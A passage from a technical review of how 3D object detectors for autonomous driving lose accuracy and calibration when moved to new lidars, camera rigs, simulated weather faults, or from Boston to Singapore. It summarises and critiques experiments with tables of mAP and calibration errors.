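| Robotaxi, then 10% of robobus | 61.8 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Robotaxi, then all robobus | 64.6 | 74.6 | 45.9 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 64.6 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 75.0 | 45.5 | 86.6 | 51.2 | 63.9 |
| Both, then robobus (middle layers) | 65.6 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 89.5 | 54.0 | 62.6 |

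A detector trained only on robobus data scored 62.0, so moving from taxi to bus lowered the score by about nine points. Using a tenth of the robobus labels recovered nearly all of that loss. The two-step method did best on both vehicles, and it raised the score on the robotaxi data from 58.6 to 64.7. But its advantage over simpler training was small. Updating every layer in the second step gave 65.1 on the robobus data instead of 65.6. Further training on pseudo-labels from a larger detector did not help, and the robotaxi detector scored 52.0 to 52.3 afterwards.

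Tanaka and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the sensors, but the scores for each class suggest a further cause. The robotaxi detector scored 11.4 points below the one trained on both datasets, and the bus class accounts for 10 of those points. Over the other four classes, the two detectors average 57.2 and 58.9. The robotaxi detector also scored only 49.7 on buses in its own data, and adding the robobus data raised this to 66.4. The robotaxi data may have contained too few buses, or too little variety among them. For cars and pedestrians, a very different arrangement of lidars reduced accuracy only slightly.

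### Thinning dense scans to match a sparse lidar

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had addressed a simpler case, in which a detector moves from one lidar to another with fewer beams. They made the training scans as sparse as those of the new lidar, and used a detector trained on the full scans to teach one that sees only the thinned scans. From Waymo to nuScenes, the method works as follows:

1. Group the Waymo points by vertical angle to find which beam each came from.
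2. Work out how many beams would give Waymo scans the same vertical spacing as nuScenes. Waymo's beams cover 20° and nuScenes' 32 beams cover 40°, so the answer is 32 × 20/40 = 16.
3. Remove half of Waymo's 64 beams and train a student detector on what is left. The student starts as a copy of the teacher. It learns from the labels and also from the teacher's internal features in places where there may be an object.
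4. Use this student as the teacher for another one trained on 16 beams, with half the points in each beam removed as well.

The method needs the specifications of the new lidar but no scans from it. For a version of the detector SECOND, it raised average precision for three-dimensional car boxes on nuScenes from 17.2 to 22.9. Correcting for car size, which had helped greatly between Germany and the United States, raised it only to 18.6. Wei and colleagues concluded that point density was the key factor. This is compatible with the earlier finding about car size, because Waymo and nuScenes have similar cars but very different lidars, whereas KITTI and Waymo both use 64-beam lidars but have different cars. The adapted detector's score on Waymo itself fell from 54.0 to 40.0, so a fleet with different lidars would need a separate version of the detector for each.

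To isolate the effect of the beams, Wei and colleagues also trained the detector PointPillars on full KITTI scans and tested it on KITTI scans with beams removed, so the cars, streets and labels stayed the same. The table gives its average precision for cars of moderate difficulty.

| Test scans | No adaptation | LiDAR Distillation | Self-training (ST3D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
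| 16 beams | 47.5 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 38.8 | 55.2 | 37.0 |

At 32 beams, training on thinned scans without a teacher gave a score of 67.0, so most of the improvement came from the teacher. Filling in the missing beams of the test scans with a neural network lowered the score to 62.6. This experiment isolates the effect of density better than the Japanese one, but it is less realistic because the thinned scans keep the KITTI lidar's mounting position and measurement noise, and removing beams at regular intervals does not reproduce the uneven spacing of many real lidars.

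In *PSA-SSL*, Nisar and Waslander (2025) applied a similar idea before using any labels. They redrew unlabelled Waymo scans as other lidars would have recorded them, and trained a network to give the same object similar internal features in both versions. They then trained it further on 1% of the labels in each of three datasets to classify individual lidar points. Redrawing the scans raised the segmentation score from 32.6 to 34.9 on nuScenes and from 37.6 to 39.1 on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point, compared with the same pretraining without redrawn scans. The largest gain, from 40.2 to 43.4, was on Waymo, where the lidar had not changed, so much of the benefit may come from more varied training data rather than familiarity with other lidars.

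### From cars to a bicycle

Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, tested a larger change in mounting. They took four detectors trained on nuScenes and ran them on scans from a bicycle in Munich. The bicycle carries two 128-beam lidars, one above the other, so its scans are much denser than those in nuScenes. The lidars also sit lower than a car's roof.

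Without adaptation, the detectors had an mAP between 48.4 and 63.5. They scored 68.5 to 79.3 on vehicles but only 27.9 to 51.8 on pedestrians. Finkbeiner and colleagues then trained them further on 941 scans labeled by a group of other detectors. The mAP rose to between 71.8 and 77.2, and the pedestrian scores to between 59.7 and 70.5.

The test set was small, with 86 scans from three 15-second recordings. Annotators labelled it by correcting the automatic labels, which may favour detectors trained on similar labels. The lidars, their height, the city and the mix of road users all changed together, so the results cannot show how much of the original weakness came from the mounting.

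### Evidence on confidence

None of these transfer experiments compared confidence with precision. The bicycle study comes closest. Finkbeiner and colleagues counted false detections with a confidence of at least 0.3, a threshold low enough to include errors that were not confident. They found that some detectors reported many pedestrians where there were only poles, plants or street furniture, and explain that these objects look more like standing people when the lidar is mounted low.

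A sparser lidar could make a detector underconfident. In the worked example, a car 20 metres from the nuScenes lidar returns as few points as a distant car in KITTI. If the detector has learned to give distant cars lower confidence, its confidence might fall by more than its precision.

A limited literature search found only one study with direct calibration figures for a change of beams or lidar, and it covers segmentation. In *Calib3D*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the ECE of a network that classifies each lidar point, using ordinary scans and scans altered to either remove beams or imitate a different lidar.

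| Scans | nuScenes | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.45% | 3.04% |
| Missing beams | 2.58% | 2.87% |
| Different lidar | 4.25% | 3.15% |

Missing beams hardly changed calibration. Imitating a different lidar clearly worsened it on nuScenes, but not on SemanticKITTI. The figures are unsigned, so they do not show whether the network became overconfident. They also cover only the points that remain in the scan, so a pedestrian between two beams does not affect them. For detectors, Beemelmanns and colleagues give D-ECE as an average over ten kinds of simulated fault, so the effect of beams cannot be separated out.

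Kong and colleagues found overconfidence at long range in ordinary scans, where accuracy fell with distance but confidence did not. They therefore modified temperature scaling so that the temperature rises with a point's distance from the lidar. On the nuScenes scans that imitated a different lidar, this reduced ECE from 4.25% to 3.20%, while a single temperature for all points reduced it only to 4.15%.

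## Camera detectors moved to a vehicle with different cameras

A lidar measures the distance to a car, so changing the lidar mostly changes how many points the car returns. A camera records the direction light came from but not the distance, so the detector has to estimate distance from the image. It learns to do this with the cameras on the training vehicle, and it can lose nearly all its accuracy on a vehicle with a different rig (the set of cameras and their positions, angles and fields of view). The main experiments on changed rigs measured accuracy but not confidence.

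### From pixels to positions

A detector can place a pixel in the space around the vehicle if it knows how far away the object in that pixel is. For a pixel at column $u$ and row $v$ with depth $D$, the position is

$$p = R\,\bigl(K^{-1}[u,v,1]^{\top} D\bigr) + d.$$

The matrix $K$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre, $R$ its orientation and $d$ its position on the vehicle. Engineers measure all three for each vehicle. The detector has to estimate the depth $D$ from the image, so it can still get a car's position wrong even with the correct parameters for a new rig.

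Detectors use this geometry in different ways. BEVDet and the camera-only version of BEVFusion use forward projection. They estimate depths across each image, project the image features into space and gather them on a grid seen from above. BEVFormer uses backward projection. It starts from fixed positions on the grid, computes where each would appear in the images and collects the features there. PETR adds an encoding of three-dimensional position to the image features instead of building a grid. Its object queries, which are learned starting guesses about objects, then use those features to produce boxes.

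A camera's field of view sets its focal length $f$, which determines how large objects look. An object of height $h$ at depth $D$ is $fh/D$ pixels tall. Widening the field of view from 65° to 90° at the same resolution shortens the focal length by 36%, so a car 20 metres away looks as large as a car 31 metres away did before. A detector that judges distance by apparent size will place the car 11 metres too far away.

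Camera height matters because detectors also judge distance by how low an object sits in the image. Raising the camera by $\Delta H$ moves an object down by $f\Delta H/D$ pixels, which makes it look closer. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a single-camera detector in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its average precision was 53.8 at the training height, 9.5 with the camera 70 centimetres lower and 7.2 with it 76 centimetres higher. Giving the detector the true depths raised the last two scores to 34.8 and 39.0. Giving it the true box sizes, which had greatly improved lidar detectors moved between Germany and the United States, barely helped, with scores of 10.3 and 7.2.

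Kumar and colleagues average the usual depth estimate with one computed from the point where the car meets the road. The two err in opposite directions when the camera height changes. Their derivation of the second estimate's error ignores how far the contact point moves in the image. If the formula includes that movement, it gives the right distance at any height, so the error they measured probably comes from the network misplacing the contact point.

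### Tilted, raised and shifted cameras

In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) trained a network on real images from one front camera to mark objects on an overhead map. On simulated test images, its IoU was 0.170 with the camera in its usual place, 0.014 when they changed the pitch by −10° and 0.003 when they raised the camera by 80 centimetres.

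They also fed the network the old camera parameters, which were now wrong. That restored the score for the raised camera to 0.170, so most of the drop there had come from the unfamiliar parameter values, not the unfamiliar view. For the tilted camera it restored only 0.078.

Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, found the same weakness in a planner, a network that turns camera images directly into a path for the vehicle. They tested it on nuScenes images re-rendered as if every camera sat one metre further along the vehicle. The average distance between the planned path and the driven path rose from 0.49 to 6.61 metres, but fell to 0.51 when they put the old camera positions and angles back into the step that computes three-dimensional positions. For VR-Drive, a planner trained partly on images rendered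 from randomly placed cameras, the distance rose only from 0.60 to 0.72 metres.

Rendering can also prepare a detector for one particular vehicle. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, simulated the cameras of an SUV and of a subcompact car in the same CARLA scenes. The subcompact's cameras sat 50 centimetres lower and closer together, with the same fields of view. The researchers then converted the SUV recordings as follows:

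1. Train a neural model of each driving sequence until it reproduces the recorded images.
2. Render the sequence again from the subcompact's camera positions.
3. Train the detector on the rendered images, using the original labels.

The table gives mAP on the subcompact, in percent. StreamPETR and BEVFormer also use earlier frames, and BEVFormer-S is the single-frame version.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Trained on rendered images |
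|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Rendering cut the average loss from 18.5 points to 7.8, but nearly all of the improvement was in the three detectors built on object queries, and BEVDet improved by only 0.1 points. The method requires about an hour and a half of training per sequence and box labels for the moving objects. Embacher and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's small loss to its fixed grid, which does not depend on where the cameras are. PETR's average position error rose from 0.74 to 1.25 metres, and BEVFormer's from 0.45 to 0.61.

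### Fourteen rigs in the same scenes

Comparing two vehicles cannot separate the effects of camera position, angle and field of view, so Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built 14 rigs in CARLA for *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*. They recorded how all road users moved in 115 scenes and replayed those movements for each rig. The base rig, R1, is an SUV with eight 65° cameras. Five variants of it each mainly change one thing: camera rotation, camera position, field of view (90° instead of 65°), or camera count (six or ten instead of eight). The other eight rigs, R2 to R9, include a sports car with four 120° cameras, a fire engine and a heavy lorry.

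Four detectors were trained on one rig at a time and tested on the others. When trained and tested on the same rig, BEVFusion had an average mAP of 0.163, BEVDet 0.155, PETR 0.149, and Fast-BEV, which projects image features into a three-dimensional grid, 0.090. The result for each transfer is the percentage of its same-rig mAP that the detector loses on the new rig, so a fall from 0.16 to 0.04 is a loss of 75%.

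BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR lost almost all their detection accuracy when the field of view differed from the training rig's. PETR and Fast-BEV had similar losses with the fire engine and the lorry. BEVDet and BEVFusion transferred better when trained on the more varied rigs, R6 to R9.

Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on a mixture of data from R1 to R6, keeping the total amount equal to that of one rig. It performed 38% worse on R7, 71% worse on R8 and 48% worse on R9 than detectors trained on those rigs. This was better than training on a single rig did on average, but no better than training on the best single rig. More data from each rig might have changed the result.

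### Predicting the loss from the camera layout

An engineer would like to know which vehicles are risky before recording anything. Bader and colleagues propose a score for this, the Rig Contrastive Distance (RigCD), which needs only the camera parameters. For camera $i$ on rig A and camera $j$ on rig B, with positions $t$, orientations $r$ and fields of view $f$, the mismatch is

$$C_{ij} = \lambda_t\,\lVert t_i - t_j\rVert + \lambda_r\, d_R(r_i, r_j) + \lambda_f\,|f_i - f_j|,$$

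where $d_R$ is the angle of the rotation between the two cameras. An algorithm pairs the cameras so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. With $N_A$ and $N_B$ cameras on the two rigs and $M$ pairs,

$$\text{RigCD} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{pairs}} C_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|N_A - N_B|}{\max(N_A, N_B)}.$$

They fitted the weights separately for each detector on R1 and its variants, then tested the score on the other rigs. They measured success by the rank correlation between RigCD and the share of accuracy lost. This correlation is 1 if both rank all transfers in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table also gives the correlation after setting one weight to zero.

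| Detector | Weights $\lambda_t$, $\lambda_r$, $\lambda_f$ | Full score | No translation | No rotation | No field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 2.43, 0.35, 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| BEVFusion | 2.18, 0.54, 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| PETR | 2.28, 0.61, 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Fast-BEV | 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Bader and colleagues conclude from the weights that camera translation matters most, then rotation, then field of view. The rest of the table only partly supports this ranking. Translation does matter most for PETR, but for BEVDet and BEVFusion, removing translation barely changes the correlation, while removing field of view halves it. Removing rotation makes no difference for any of the four detectors.

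The units probably explain the contradiction. RigCD adds raw differences, and the paper doesn't give their units, but a companion measure divides rotation by π and field of view by 180, which implies radians and degrees. If positions are in metres, $\lambda_t$ is a weight per metre and $\lambda_f$ a weight per degree, so the two numbers can't be meaningfully compared directly. Widening every camera from 65° to 90° adds 25 × 0.227 = 5.7 to BEVDet's mismatch, as much as moving every camera 2.3 metres. The equivalent is 3.3 metres for BEVFusion and 1.2 metres for PETR. If the fields of view were in radians, the same widening would add only 0.1 for BEVDet, and removing such a small term would be very unlikely to halve the correlation.

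Units may also explain Fast-BEV's low correlation of 0.10. Its weights are all exactly 1, which suggests that the fitting procedure never moved from its starting point. At a weight of 1 per degree, field of view outweighs everything else, and removing it raises the correlation to 0.68. When Bader and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all four detectors together, Fast-BEV reached 0.59 and the others 0.68 to 0.74, so the 0.10 reflects a failed fit more than anything peculiar to Fast-BEV.

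RigCD has another weakness as a forecast because its value is the same from rig A to rig B as from B to A, whereas the losses depended on which rig supplied the training data. Its field-of-view weight also depends on a single altered rig, because the fit used only R1 and its variants.

The benchmark is also simulated, and its detectors have low accuracy to begin with. BEVDet scored 0.155 here, compared with 0.442 on the SUV in the test by Embacher and colleagues, which used the same simulator. The object classes differ, but Embacher and colleagues also had 700 training scenes, while Bader and colleagues had 80 for training and validation together. For a detector that starts at 0.090, a change of only 0.009 is a 10% change. The drop under a new field of view is too large for the low starting accuracy to matter, but smaller differences between rigs may be noise.

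These are all accuracy scores, so they do not show whether the misplaced boxes were confident errors. The benchmark could be used to test this directly, because nearly the same labelled objects appear under every rig. A tester could compare confidence with precision on R1 and on its 90° variant. Bader and colleagues leave uncertainty on unseen rigs to future work.

### Real vehicles

The cameras in the public datasets differ about as much as the simulated ones. In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that nuScenes has six cameras about 1.5 metres above the ground, five with a 65° field of view and one with 90°. Waymo has five 50° cameras at 2.1 metres, none of them facing backwards. The team moved BEVDepth, a forward-projection detector, between datasets, and the table gives its mAP for vehicles within 50 metres. For the last row, they re-rendered the nuScenes scenes with both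 datasets' camera layouts, so only the rig changed.

| Transfer | No adaptation | CoIn3D | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Waymo | 0.040 | 0.381 | 0.552 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 0.032 | 0.349 | 0.475 |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 0.112 | 0.375 | 0.602 |
| nuScenes, re-rendered with Waymo's cameras | 0.126 | 0.401 | 0.436 |

Changing only the camera rig cut the detector's score from 0.436 to 0.126, so the rig can account for most of the drop between nuScenes and Waymo without differences in scenery or labelling. CoIn3D recovered nearly all of the loss in the re-rendered scenes but left a larger gap on real Waymo images, which also differ in scenery and labelling.

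CoIn3D corrects the image features for focal length, adds maps of the distance to the ground at each pixel, and trains on images rendered from randomly placed cameras. With the rendered images alone, BEVDepth scored 0.041 on Waymo. Adding the focal-length correction raised this to 0.332, and the remaining changes together added only 0.049. This agrees with the simulated result that field of view mattered more than camera position for BEVDet and BEVFusion, which, like BEVDepth, use forward projection.

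BEVFormer performed well when Embacher and colleagues moved it from an SUV to a subcompact, but it scored 0.054 when Kuang and colleagues moved it from nuScenes to Waymo. The first test kept the focal length constant. BEVFormer's fixed grid probably protects it against modest changes in camera position but not against a new focal length.

An older remedy, *UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), also did worse outside the simulator. It warps the images from any rig into a shared set of virtual cameras, so the detector always receives the same layout. The warp needs a depth for every pixel, which it estimates by assuming that nearby pixels show flat ground and all others lie at one fixed distance. In CARLA, the detectors lost little accuracy between rigs. Kuang and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.144 when they tested the method from nuScenes to Waymo, and they attribute this result to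 the warp distorting the shape of the scene.

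## 3D detectors under simulated bad weather and from Boston to Singapore

The experiments on new lidars and camera rigs measured how accurately detectors found and placed objects, but not whether their confidence was justified. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured calibration for a camera detector and a lidar detector under simulated weather and sensor faults, and for the camera detector after a move from Boston to Singapore. The simulated faults made calibration worse, but corrections fitted on clean data, one for each object class, still removed much of the error.

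### The detectors and the simulated faults

The camera detector was PETR. The lidar detector, which the paper calls SECOND, combines SECOND's point encoder with the transformer that PETR uses to turn object queries into boxes. The researchers trained both on nuScenes, then fitted corrections on 40% of its validation scenes and tested on the other 60%.

A detection counted as correct if its centre was within two metres of a real object's centre. The researchers computed D-ECE for each of the ten object classes and averaged the results, so traffic cones counted as much as cars. They also averaged over twelve confidence cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60, because D-ECE can change a lot with the cut-off. Averaging over cut-offs gives confident detections extra weight, since a detection with confidence 0.7 is included at all twelve cut-offs and one with confidence 0.07 is included at only one.

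The simulated faults, or corruptions, came from *MultiCorrupt*, an earlier benchmark in which Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered the nuScenes recordings in ten ways, each at three severities.

| Corruption | Sensors | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (visibility) | Both | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snow (rate of fall) | Both | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| Motion blur (jitter) | Both | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
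| Spatial misalignment | Both | 1°, 20% of the time | 2°, 40% | 3°, 60% |
| Temporal misalignment (frozen frames) | Both | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Darkness (lower means noisier) | Camera | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Brightness (amount added) | Camera | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Missing camera frames | Camera | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Points removed | Lidar | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Beams left, of 32 | Lidar | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The 2026 paper describes its results as averages over all the corruptions, but its appendix shows that they cover only five for PETR (snow, fog, motion blur, brightness and darkness) and six for SECOND (snow, fog, motion blur, missing beams, missing points and spatial misalignment).

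### Calibration before and after corruption

The table gives D-ECE in percent. A global correction uses one function for all classes, and a class-wise correction uses a separate one for each. The researchers fitted every correction on clean data.

| Correction | PETR, clean | PETR, corrupted | SECOND, clean | SECOND, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, global | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
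| Temperature scaling, class-wise | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Platt scaling, class-wise | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Isotonic regression, global | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, class-wise | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Corruption raised the calibration error of both uncorrected detectors by about half. SECOND was much more accurate than PETR on clean data, with an mAP of 54.5 against 38.3, but its calibration was worse without correction. After class-wise Platt scaling or isotonic regression, SECOND was better calibrated than PETR on both clean and corrupted data.

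On corrupted data, class-wise isotonic regression removed 43% of PETR's calibration error and 69% of SECOND's. Both detectors then had a lower D-ECE than they had on clean data without the correction. Global isotonic regression removed 8% of PETR's error and 30% of SECOND's. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that under corruption the post-hoc methods end up close to the uncalibrated detector, which is true of the global corrections for PETR but not of class-wise isotonic regression.

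Class-wise fitting helps because detections with the same score can be correct at different rates in different classes. If detections scored 0.5 are correct 60% of the time for cars but 30% of the time for traffic cones, no single function of the score can correct both. A global function mostly fits the most common classes, while the D-ECE used here weights all classes equally. An average over all detections would therefore probably show a smaller advantage for class-wise fitting.

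D-ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so its rise from 3.0% to 7.4% doesn't show whether PETR became overconfident. The paper's example reliability diagram, which uses clean data, shows overconfidence for the uncorrected SECOND.

The location-aware error, LaECE, gives more information about whether confidence was too high or too low. After class-wise isotonic regression, PETR's LaECE was 22.9% on clean data and 24.3% on corrupted data, so corruption added little. LaECE's target also falls with distance from the true centre, so it can never be higher than precision. Underconfidence can therefore account for at most 7.4 of the 24.3 points, and overconfidence must account for at least 16.9. PETR's recalibrated confidence was a fair estimate of whether an object lay within two metres, but far too high as an estimate of how accurately the detector had placed it.

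### Adjusting confidence for unfamiliar objects

Ordinary post-hoc calibration applies the same correction to every detection with the same score. In density-aware calibration, the correction also depends on how closely a detection resembles those in the training data. The idea comes from image classification. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) measured the distance from an image's internal features to their neighbours in the training set and raised the temperature as that distance grew. Compared with temperature scaling, this reduced average ECE over clean and corrupted photographs from 6.6% to 4.8% for one network but left it at 8.8% for another.

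Beemelmanns and colleagues adapted the idea to detectors that use object queries:

1. Run the detector on its training scenes. For each correct detection, store the final query, a list of 256 numbers from which the detector computes the box and class.
2. For each class, train a normalizing flow on the stored queries. This is a network that transforms a complicated distribution into a simple bell-shaped one, so it can estimate how common queries like a given one were in training. This estimate is the density.
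3. Compute the density of each new detection's query, and rescale its logarithm to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Subtract the average value for the clean calibration scenes and divide by their standard deviation. The result, $z$, is 0 for a typical detection and negative for an unfamiliar one.
5. Use $z$ to adjust the temperature of that detection.

The adjusted temperature is

$$T(z) = T\,\bigl[1 + \gamma\tanh(s z)\bigr],$$

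where $T$ is the ordinary temperature and $s$ sets how strongly density matters. The researchers fitted both on the clean calibration scenes. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, $\gamma$ limits the change. They set it to 0.2, so the temperature can change by at most 20%.

Suppose $s=-1$ and a detector's detections with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time in its home city, so $T=1$. A detection with $z=-2$ gets a temperature of 1 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 1.19. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20, and dividing it by 1.19 gives a confidence of 0.86. If such detections are right only 70% of the time, the detector is still overconfident by 0.16. Lowering its confidence to 0.7 would take a temperature of about 2.6.

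Raising $\gamma$ to 0.4 reduced SECOND's D-ECE under corruption only from 13.0% to 12.7% and did not improve PETR's, so this limit was not the main obstacle in practice. A more basic problem is that a higher temperature moves every confidence towards 0.5. In the example, an unfamiliar detection at 0.2 would rise to 0.24. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores down, which may explain why it did better than temperature scaling.

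For isotonic regression, the researchers compute a weighted sum of the confidence and $z$, using fitted weights, then fit the step function to that sum. Local temperature scaling, a segmentation method, also varies the correction, but from pixel to pixel.

### How much the density adds

Adding density to class-wise isotonic regression reduced average D-ECE under corruption from 7.4% to 7.2% for PETR and from 7.1% to 6.9% for SECOND. Switching from one global function to a separate function for each class had already reduced it by 4.5 percentage points for PETR and 8.6 for SECOND.

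Density helped global isotonic regression more, reducing SECOND's error under corruption from 15.7% to 10.0%. But it also reduced the error on clean data from 9.9% to 5.2%, so most of this gain did not depend on corruption. This may be because the density model learns only from correct detections, so false ones may differ from its training data even in clean scenes.

The results for individual corruptions are also mixed. The table gives D-ECE in percent for class-wise isotonic regression, without and with density.

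| Corruption | PETR, without | PETR, with | SECOND, without | SECOND, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 | – | – |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Missing beams | – | – | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Missing points | – | – | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | – | 11.0 | 9.3 |

Adding density to isotonic regression made calibration worse for both detectors in fog, and for SECOND in snow. It improved PETR's average calibration error only because of the results in darkness. Excluding darkness, the average would be 7.2% for plain isotonic regression and 7.4% with density.

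The evidence for using density is stronger with LaECE, which fell from 24.3% to 22.2% for PETR and from 11.1% to 9.3% for SECOND. The normalizing flow takes about nine milliseconds per batch of 300 on a data-centre chip. A simpler density model takes 0.6 milliseconds, but it left PETR's D-ECE at 7.4%, the same as without density.

### Uncertainty about the box

Both detectors also output a variance for each coordinate of a box's centre and size, and a similar number for its heading. For a coordinate with true value $x$, prediction $\hat{x}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the training loss is

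$$\frac{(\hat{x}-x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2.$$

The first term penalises errors more heavily when the variance is small, and the second term penalises a large variance. The average loss is lowest when the variance equals the typical squared error.

To test the variances, the researchers turned them into intervals and measured their coverage. If $\hat{\pi}(p)$ is the actual coverage of intervals that should contain a share $p$ of the true values, the miscalibration area is

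$$\text{MCA} = \int_0^1 \bigl|\hat{\pi}(p) - p\bigr|\,dp.$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution but the detector's predicted standard deviations are half the correct size, its 90% intervals contain the true value only 59% of the time, and MCA is 20.5%. Standard deviations twice the correct size give the same MCA, so this measure also doesn't show whether the detector is overconfident or underconfident.

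The table gives MCA in percent for position, size and heading, with class-wise corrections.

| Correction | PETR, clean | PETR, corrupted | SECOND, clean | SECOND, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 / 4.6 / 11.4 | 5.1 / 6.2 / 12.5 | 4.7 / 4.6 / 14.6 | 6.4 / 6.3 / 16.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.7 / 2.1 / 8.1 | 3.8 / 4.2 / 10.3 | 1.5 / 1.9 / 6.0 | 5.3 / 5.1 / 8.4 |
| Density-aware | 1.5 / 2.1 / 8.1 | 3.5 / 4.2 / 9.5 | 1.5 / 1.8 / 6.0 | 4.0 / 3.9 / 8.1 |

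These errors are fairly small. For normally distributed errors, an MCA of 6.4% means the predicted standard deviations are about 18% too small or 22% too large. But MCA includes only detections within two metres of a real object. If fog makes a detector place a car three metres from its true position, the detection counts as wrong in D-ECE and is left out of MCA, so MCA probably understates how badly corruption affects position estimates.

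Density helped SECOND's position estimates overall, but under spatial misalignment it raised their MCA from 7.6% to 8.9%. At a distance of 30 metres, a 3° rotation moves a car by 1.6 metres without changing its shape, so the car may still resemble those in the detector's training data.

### From Boston to Singapore

For the change of city, the researchers trained PETR on the Boston scenes in nuScenes, fitted corrections for each class there and tested it on the Singapore scenes. The table gives the errors in percent.

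| Correction | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 26.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5 | 25.7 |
| Platt scaling | 6.3 | 24.9 |
| Isotonic regression | 5.1 | 24.7 |
| Density-aware isotonic regression | 3.6 | 21.8 |

Isotonic regression fitted in Boston halved D-ECE in Singapore, and adding density reduced it by another 1.5 points, far more than it did under simulated corruption. This is the best evidence for the method, but it covers only one detector and only the move from Boston to Singapore.

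The experiment does not show how much moving from Boston to Singapore hurt the detector, because the paper gives no result for the same detector on held-out Boston scenes. PETR's 8.6% on the ordinary test is a poor substitute because that version trained on both cities. The Boston detector also had much less training data, since Boston supplies only 467 of the 850 scenes in the training and validation data, according to *DualCross* (2023).

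The paper doesn't report PETR's accuracy in Singapore either. *BEVUDA++* (2025) reports that the camera detector BEVDepth, trained on Boston, had an mAP of only 0.115 in Singapore. Training on unlabelled Singapore images with the BEVUDA++ method gave 0.152. If PETR did similarly badly, it may have missed most of the road users, which D-ECE would not show.

Without correction, MCA in Singapore was 10.1% for position and 11.8% for size, nearly twice the values under simulated corruption. This is evidence against Beemelmanns and colleagues' suggestion that box geometry changes relatively little between locations. Temperature scaling reduced the Singapore values to 8.6% and 7.5%, and density-based correction reduced them to 8.4% and 7.4%. Different vehicle sizes in the two cities could explain part of the error, as could the smaller training set, but the experiment did not isolate either effect.

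### Why ensembles and dropout did badly

The researchers also tested a deep ensemble of six detectors and Monte Carlo dropout with six passes, using only clean data. Neither improved on a single uncorrected detector.

| Method | PETR: mAP | PETR: D-ECE | PETR: position MCA | SECOND: mAP | SECOND: D-ECE | SECOND: position MCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 38.3 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 54.5 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
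| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.9 | 9.5 | 35.9 | 51.8 | 16.5 | 31.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 33.2 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 16.0 | 23.1 |

An ensemble of image classifiers can average its members' probabilities directly, but six detectors produce six lists of boxes, and the software must first match the boxes that belong to the same object. Here a clustering algorithm grouped nearby boxes of the same class, discarded any box without a match and averaged the boxes in each group. The procedure followed *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), an earlier method for lidar detectors, which used the KITTI dataset with three classes. nuScenes has ten classes and often contains rows of traffic cones or barriers, and the clustering merged neighbouring objects into one.

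With one version of the clustering, enlarging the ensemble from six to twelve detectors lowered PETR's mAP from 27.5 to 23.5 and raised D-ECE from 10.4% to 11.2%. Discarding lone boxes also removes the clearest cases of disagreement, in which one detector predicts an object and the other five do not.

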